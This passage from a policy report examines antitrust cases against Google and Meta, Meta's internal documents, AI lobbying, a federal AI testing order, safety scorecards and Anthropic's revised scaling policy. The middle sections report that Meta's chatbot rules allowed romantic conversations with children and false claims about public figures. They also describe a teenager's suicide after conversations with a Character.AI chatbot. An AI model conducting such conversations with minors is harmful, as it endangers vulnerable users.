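The Google search case is still on appeal more than six years after the government sued. Enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it competed on merit. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according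 to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also still disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Google says enforcers want more than Judge Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Google advertising technology

When a web page loads, software holds an auction for the advertising space on it. Google owns the software that many publishers use to sell the space (DFP), the most popular tool for buying it (AdWords) and an exchange that connects the two (AdX). Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied its exchange to its publisher software. The government wanted Google to sell both.

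Brinkema decided that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Digiday reported that during the trial she had worried there was no credible buyer, since an obvious candidate like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. Appeals could also have delayed a sale for years in a market that was changing quickly. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) points out that Brinkema counted AI among the things that might disrupt the market. Montoya thinks the demand for a buyer was unfair, because interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business.

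Finding a buyer would be even harder for a frontier lab. Few companies could afford Gemini, and most of those that could are firms that critics already consider too powerful. But a break-up does not always need a buyer. AT&T's shareholders received shares in the new regional telephone companies, and Google's shareholders could likewise receive shares in a separate AI company.

Instead of ordering a sale, the judge required Google's publisher software to work with rival exchanges as well as it does with Google's own. AdWords may not steer advertisers' bids to Google's exchange unless this serves the advertisers' instructions. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the government had requested. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that government lawyers had warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect".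 A similar rule for AI would have the same weakness. To check that Google's cloud served Claude as well as Gemini, an inspector would have to understand systems that Google designs and can change at any time.

Critics thought the two rulings were too timid. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies did not match the seriousness of the offences. Investors seemed untroubled. The share price of Google's parent company rose 45% in the year after the search ruling, though much of that probably reflects enthusiasm for AI.

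Brinkema's ruling started a 30-day deadline for a proposed final judgment, according to Rijo's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised the changes she ordered but did not rule out appealing her refusal to require a break-up.

### Meta

The FTC tried to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that the company, now called Meta, made them to protect a monopoly in social networking among friends and family. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled after a six-week trial that the FTC had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly now, whether or not it held one when it made the purchases. People had moved to short videos, so Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube.

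In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Boasberg noted how much the market had changed in the five years since the FTC sued Meta. Meta makes the same argument on appeal. Friends' posts make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

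If Boasberg's approach stands, it will be hard to use monopoly law against a frontier lab. The government would have to show that the lab has a monopoly at the time of the trial, several years after it sued, in a market where the leading model changes every few months. The Meta case also supports stricter merger control. The FTC reviewed the Instagram deal in 2012 and let it go ahead. Blocking it then would have been far simpler than separating the companies more than a decade later.

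### Partnerships between clouds and AI labs

Competition agencies can also examine a deal before anyone has a monopoly, and several did so when cloud companies began to invest in AI labs. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had received shares in the labs and rights to some of their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to be an exclusive supplier. The labs had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds.

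FTC staff thought the deals might make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and for the labs to switch cloud providers. They also warned that the investors could see confidential technical and business information. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law in their report, and no order followed from it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first had to decide whether each deal counted as a merger that it could review.

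| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: outside the CMA's powers | Microsoft's stake gave it too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: cleared | Hiring most of the staff counted as a merger but did little harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside its powers | Anthropic's British business was too small |
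| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside its powers | Google had too little influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside its powers | Microsoft had influence, but had not gained control |

The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission dropped its review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection after the EU's highest court limited its power to examine smaller mergers.

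These decisions depended on whether the cloud company controlled the lab, so they covered few partnerships. A cloud company can have great power over a lab as its supplier without owning any voting shares. Size is less of an obstacle to review than it was in 2024. A lab with Anthropic's present revenue would almost certainly be large enough for British review, but regulators would still have to decide whether the cloud company controlled it. Merger law also gave the agencies no reason to ask whether a partnership made a lab more or less careful.

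### Rules made in advance

The European Union has gone furthest in setting rules that apply before anyone proves harm. Under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, the European Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of duties. For example, they may not rank their own products above competitors' and must let rival products work with their operating systems. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or order the sale of part of its business if it breaks the rules systematically.

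The EU's Digital Markets Act has worked faster than the American lawsuits. Its duties took effect in March 2024, and 13 months later the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Both fines are small for companies of this size, and they do not prove that any market has become more competitive.

The original list of services in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not name AI models. The usual test for a gatekeeper counts users, which suits a social network better than a cloud company with business customers. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers even if they do not meet that test.

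American supporters of advance rules want to go further. Their main proposals would affect AI risk in different ways:

- Vertical separation, which AI Now favours, would remove a conflict of interest but leave the labs dependent on the same clouds.
- Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to move their data and software between clouds or models. A business could switch more easily during an outage, although each new connection between systems also gives attackers another way in.
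- Non-discrimination rules, such as those of Ramzanali and Wheeler, would have to let a provider refuse a customer for safety reasons, but stop it from using safety as an excuse to exclude competitors.
- Public cloud capacity, which Sitaraman supports, would let universities and small companies do research without renting computers from a competitor. Given what the leading labs spend on computing, it would probably help safety researchers more than it would help anyone to start a frontier lab.
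- Merger limits would stop the largest companies from buying young competitors or hiring away their leaders. In the race models, however, a merger between two frontier labs reduces danger, so a strict ban could have a cost.

*Antitrust Undone* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues against using antitrust to attack companies for being large. It contrasts Europe's attempt to preserve decentralised markets with the American focus on efficiency and benefits to consumers. There is some evidence that European rules delay new products. Apple released its AI features on European iPhones about five months later than in the United States and blamed the DMA, saying the law might force it to weaken security. Someone who wants slower AI development may not mind such a delay, but it held back finished products and probably did little to slow research.

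### Whether enforcement comes too late

The best-known case for acting earlier comes from two former Obama administration officials, Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025) responded to the search ruling by calling for a forward-looking policy. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argued that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with fast-moving technology markets.

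The government sued Google over search two years before ChatGPT was released. The case took 45 months to reach a verdict, while the whole takeoff in Gan's main scenario lasts 18 months. If a case against a frontier lab began in December 2026 and moved at the same pace as the search case, the appeal would still be undecided in early 2033.

A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before the case ends. Google rewrote some of its contracts during the search case, and weeks before the remedies hearing it told three Android partners that they were free to install and promote competing AI assistants. This came early enough to matter for AI, though it did little for search engines that had already failed.

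Courts are slow partly because they demand evidence. Crandall and Hazlett (2023) defend this standard against proposals for a special digital regulator, which they fear would repeat the history of earlier industry regulators that companies used to profit at others' expense. That risk is real, and rules written in advance can also misjudge where a market is going. In 2020, few people would have written a rule for chatbots. But a court's failure to act when it should can be just as serious a mistake, and a safety regulator cannot wait for proof of a catastrophe.

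Another reply is that AI markets are already competitive, so intervention is unnecessary. Mehta agreed that the generative AI market was highly competitive. New companies such as DeepSeek had built leading models within months, investors had plenty of money, and no model stayed ahead for long. Yet OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%. Those shares put the Herfindahl–Hirschman index at about 7,300, four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

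Both descriptions can be true, since most people used one product while several labs competed fiercely to build the best model. That competition weakens the antitrust case against the labs, but it is not a reason to worry less about safety.

Competition may not last, either. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a collapse like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After a financial panic in 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt American railways into a few large systems. If Anthropic ran short of money in an AI collapse, Google and Amazon would be two of its largest creditors because of its long-term computing contracts, and also among its most likely buyers. American law sometimes permits an otherwise illegal merger when a company is about to fail and has no better buyer.

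A collapse would also reduce the number of labs and the money for training new models. Both effects might slow the race, but they would leave more power with the surviving companies. The best time to limit such purchases is while the labs still have other sources of money.

### What a remedy for AI risk would have to change

No court or agency designed any of these remedies to make AI safer. The search order comes closest, by requiring companies that want Google's data to meet security standards, accept regular privacy audits and pose no risk to national security. These conditions protect the data but do not address the safety of the companies' AI models. The order may even intensify the AI race slightly, because it helps more AI companies compete with Google.

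A remedy for AI risk would need a legal basis other than Section 2 of the Sherman Act, under which a judge can act only if a company has gained or kept a monopoly by excluding competitors. Whether a lab breaks this law does not depend on how careful it is, so a reckless lab with a small market share could comply with it. Congress would have to pass a law that applied to any developer of sufficiently dangerous models, regardless of its market share.

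A break-up for safety would also need a different aim from the Google cases, in which the judges tried to open a market to more competitors. Each new company would have to meet the same safety standards and accept the same limits on how fast it could develop new models, or the extra competitor might worsen the race to build AI. A court would have to decide who received the model weights. If both companies kept a copy, thieves would have two targets, and if only one did, the other might rush to catch up.

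Nuclear power offers a precedent for controlling who takes over a dangerous business. When American utilities sold their reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to approve each licence transfer and checked that the buyer had the necessary skills and money. A similar agency for AI could refuse a buyer with poor security, or require a new company to keep enough safety researchers. It would need its own experts and the power to inspect unreleased models. Its authority would have to last longer than the two Google orders, which end after six years, because the companies would keep building more dangerous models.

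## What internal documents, lawsuits and lobbying records show

Governments that leave AI risk to large companies assume that the companies will act on the dangers they discover, even when this costs them money. Internal documents are the most direct evidence of whether they do, because the staff who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them. The fullest record comes from Meta and mostly concerns social media. Meta studied the harm to its users more closely than the public knew and dealt with some of it, but its managers also rejected changes that staff had proposed.

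### The Facebook documents

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began a series of articles based on thousands of pages of internal documents from Facebook, as Meta was then called. Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied them before she left. The most quoted page was a 2019 slide about Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook answered that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. On 11 of the 12 problems in its survey, such as loneliness, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. This reply is reasonable, and asking teenagers what makes them feel worse can't establish the cause. But Facebook had kept the findings to itself, so parents and outside researchers couldn't evaluate them.

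Other pages are better evidence of how managers treated a known problem. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that people would comment on and share. Its data scientists later found that this rewarded outrage and false stories, and suggested giving less weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing. Facebook did so for posts about civic matters and health. When staff proposed going further in 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not agree if it materially reduced the interactions the feed was meant to produce. He later called it "deeply illogical" to think that the company promoted anger for profit, saying that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts.

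The documents also described a programme that shielded politicians, celebrities and other prominent users from normal enforcement of Facebook's rules. It covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, which it set up and funds to review its decisions, that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Outside evaluators of frontier labs could have the same problem, because they also depend on the labs for much of their information.

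Within two weeks of the first article, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In October 2023 more than 40 states sued Meta, alleging that it had knowingly built addictive features into its products.

### Trials over harm to minors

In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts suing Meta. According to the filing, Meta's researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says it did so because the method was flawed.

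Two cases about young users led to verdicts in 2026. In one, in Los Angeles, a young woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It also found YouTube's owner, Google, liable. A judge let the $6 million verdict stand, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube did the same.

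A New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the mental health harms its apps caused, and returned a $375 million verdict. A judge then added $567 million and ruled that Meta must take measures to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The total, $942 million, is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned, as Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) noted. But New Mexico has only about 0.6% of the US population. The same award per person nationwide would be roughly $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit.

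A separate New Mexico case, not about minors, produced a much larger penalty. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that the jury found Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations of state law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed $219 billion. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported that Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, and that the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays.

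Meta's $25 billion penalty in New Mexico equals five months of profit and is the company's largest fine ever, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). Meta has strong grounds for a reduction on appeal, according to legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

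These juries decided whether Meta and Google had broken the law, not whether social media harms teenagers in general, which researchers still dispute. The New Mexico verdicts are more relevant to AI because they are about honesty. If a company misleads the public about harms it has measured, a government can't safely rely on what that company reports about its AI models and needs its own access to the evidence.

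### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that raised the same concerns about AI. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to do. They could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They could also produce false information about public figures if they labelled it as untrue.

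Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That is hard to reconcile with the rules' approval. Meta has a large staff to review safety rules, and its legal, public policy and engineering teams had all approved these, as had its chief ethicist.

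The document was a rulebook, so it does not show how often the chatbots behaved this way. A later filing by New Mexico alleged that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and four other firms to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The order was part of an inquiry, and the commission had not found that any of the firms had broken the law.

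### A small company with the same failure

One of the other four was Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters. Its founders had left Google, where they had built a chatbot that the company was reluctant to release. One of them, Noam Shazeer, said afterwards that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Character.AI responded by adding safety features and argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claims against Google. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with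 Garcia and several other families, so no court decided what Character.AI had known or whether its product caused the death.

In August 2024, Google rehired the start-up's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology, without buying the company. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal want agencies to review deals of this kind as mergers.

Character.AI shows that a chatbot company can fail children without dominating any market. The start-up had far fewer people than Meta to check its product, and it had a strong reason to keep users talking. Each company created by a horizontal break-up of Meta would still have that reason. Google's early reluctance gives some support to the view that large firms are more careful because they have a reputation to lose, but Meta approved its rules despite having a reputation to lose as well.

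A company's size also affects whether the people it harms can collect damages. Investors valued Character.AI at about $1 billion in 2023, so a judgment like the $942 million one against Meta in New Mexico would probably have bankrupted it. People with claims against a bankrupt company must share what is left with its other creditors, whereas Meta could pay a billion dollars out of a week's profit. This is an argument for large firms, or for requiring small ones to carry insurance. But the ease with which Meta could pay is also a reason to doubt that lawsuits alone will make large firms careful.

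### Why the worst documents become public

Documents like these usually become public because something has gone wrong. Haugen chose pages that alarmed her, and lawyers ask for records that help their case, so memos about products that managers quietly improved rarely come out.

The documents prove that certain things happened at Meta, but they can't show how often, or whether Meta is worse than a competitor that nobody has sued. A company that overrules its safety staff in 2 of 100 decisions would look the same as one that does so in 40 if a lawsuit revealed two of those decisions from each.

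Internal documents can also make companies that study their own harms look worse than companies that don't. Facebook had embarrassing research because it paid people to study its users, while a company that never looks for harm has no such research to leak. If courts and newspapers punish only companies that investigate themselves, others will investigate less. A law requiring companies to measure certain harms and report the results would reduce this problem, since every company would then have the same kinds of records.

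OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had no leak on the scale of Haugen's. That may mean they behave better, but most of their products are newer and fewer cases against them have reached trial.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Records of political spending are less selective, because federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying every quarter. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives totals for the first half of 2026:

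| Company | Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | Compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | about the same |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | about the same |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly three times as much |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly twice as much |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The independent labs still spend less than the platform firms but are catching up. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

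Lobbying reports list the bills and issues a company worked on but not which side it took. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI and asks for stricter rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a campaign group, went further than these records support when he told the Project that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Election money also came from both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their leaders and investors to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. Most of the spending came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates:

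- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money was not for elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

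Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

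The money may have had effects that election results don't show, even where it failed to change the outcome. A lawmaker who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to write a similar bill. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, where it was unlikely to change who won but could earn the goodwill of people who were sure to be in Congress. Still, politicians also had a strong reason to resist the industry, because voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the day of the general election.

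### What the companies asked for

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, August 2026) described clear differences between the companies. The last column lists plausible benefits to each company, not proven motives.

| Company | Position in 2026 | How it could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A national safety standard that replaces state laws | One set of rules is cheaper to follow than many |
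| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases. State laws stay unless Congress passes one as strong | Rivals that test less would have to spend more |
| Google | An industry-backed body under federal oversight to check voluntary audits | Audits stay voluntary |
| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | No early limits on models with open weights | Fewer limits on releases, and more buyers for Nvidia's chips |

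Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, which Congress would then adopt as a national standard. The company's plan would produce binding rules, but it would also favour whoever has the most influence over the first few states.

A company's general statements are a poor guide to what it does about a particular bill. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license AI models. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 from counting as high-risk under its AI Act. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and tests for the most expensive models. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, received many of them, and then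 said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic later endorsed a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

A company's support for a binding rule is better evidence of responsibility if the rule would burden the company. SB 53 mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so the bill it endorsed required little new of it. A power to block dangerous releases would burden Anthropic far more, because it depends on new models for its income. Anthropic's support for that power is therefore stronger evidence, though a company risks little by supporting a law it expects Congress never to pass.

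### Who set the federal testing threshold

President Trump's June 2026 order on AI is the closest thing to a direct test of the companies' influence. A May draft would have let developers submit their most capable models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. In the hours before, Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, each called him. They warned that reviews could slow AI development, according to The Decoder, and Trump cancelled the ceremony.

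The sequence looks like capture, but accounts of the cause differ. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the callers had persuaded the White House, and that OpenAI had supported the order. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Both accounts could be right, since lobbyists are most effective with people who already partly agree with them.

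The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not support the claim that five companies were helping to design the threshold at which a model needs government scrutiny. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* makes this claim, repeating a TechTimes investigation. Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides the threshold in consultation with other officials. Agencies may share test results with developers "as appropriate".

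The companies' formal role is in the voluntary framework, which the order directs agencies to design "with AI developers". The framework covers how a company learns whether its model is above the threshold, how it gives the government access, and how it helps choose the partners who can use the model early. The order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. Companies may have influenced the threshold informally, but the public record does not show that they did.

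Secrecy makes this hard to settle. On 4 August more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, reviewed the White House's framework for testing AI models at a closed meeting. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) and had still not published them on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). At the meeting, officials said that models with open weights would be exempt for now. The exemption matches what Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia wanted. It is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

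Other events that summer suggest that the labs did not control their regulator. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two best models offline. OpenAI had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one at a time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. A government with that much discretion may favour some companies over others, which would give all of them a reason to please the president. Like regulatory capture, this danger is an argument against partnership.

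### How strong the evidence of capture is

The main research on capture in AI policy predates this evidence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems governments discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Nine said companies control information regulators need. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing rules, and less about rules that shut out small competitors. The interviews help identify where to look, but they record what experts believed and can't measure how much any law changed.

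The labs know the most about their unreleased models, so a regulator who refused to talk to them would write worse tests. Lobbying is also a normal way for any group to tell lawmakers what a bill would do, and the companies' efforts often offset each other, as they did over Bores.

Proving capture requires showing that a rule serves the companies at the public's expense, and that their influence is the reason. The change from 90 days to 30 meets only part of that standard, because nobody has shown that 30 days is too short to test a model, and Trump had his own objections. For ordinary regulations, US agencies usually publish a draft, the comments they receive and their reasons for any changes. Doing the same for the testing framework, with the classified parts removed, would let outsiders compare what each company asked for with what it got.

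## How companies score on safety promises and outside tests

Leaked documents and lawsuits mostly concern Meta, and they show a company at its worst. Scorecards and tests cover many more companies and apply the same standard to each. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than the platform firms on most of these measures, though no company does well. A good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because scorecards mostly grade what companies publish about themselves and tests cover only the behaviour their designers thought to look for.

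### Promises to the White House

Eight more companies joined the first seven signers of the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists actions that would count towards keeping each of the eight commitments and gives companies points for those they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

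OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Low scores can have causes other than carelessness. The commitments suit developers of the most capable models better than they suit a software company such as Adobe, and Apple had about a year less than the first signers to act on them.

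Companies did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This result is hard to interpret because a company with excellent defences has a good reason not to describe them.

The study's main criticism is that the White House accepted vaguely worded promises and set up no way to check them, so two years later the public still could not tell how far most companies had kept their word.

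### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies in more depth. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five companies answered.

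Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
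|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
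| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Almost every company's weakest domain was existential safety, which means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling such systems. These three scored higher than the rest because they do more research on the problem and support outside researchers.

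A company can raise its grade for safety frameworks or information sharing by publishing better documents. The current harms domain is closer to a measure of results, since it covers performance on safety benchmarks, resistance to tampering and the handling of serious incidents. The gaps between companies are much smaller in this domain. Google's overall score is more than twice Alibaba's, but its current harms grade is only one step higher, a C against a C-. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall but below both on current harms, partly because of its record with children.

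Some of the changes in rank since the previous edition, in winter 2025, also reflect how much companies disclosed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the Index began, did not answer the survey. Answering is one of the 37 indicators. But xAI's F for current harms has a more serious cause, the sexual images that people made with its chatbot Grok.

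The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' official reports as true and can't judge their security against theft or the attitudes of their staff. Mistral, which came last, objects that the Index penalises developers of open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The objection has some merit for indicators such as preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once the weights are public, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework to grade.

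The experts' comments are often more useful than the grades because they describe who could stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. It is unclear whether anyone below the top executives at Google DeepMind can halt a release. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after some period of broad use inside the company, which is too late if a model can cause harm before its release.

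### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Other labs published similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

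Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to change his mind.

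In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. One of the Index's experts said Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing under certain conditions. The company had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the version list on its website.

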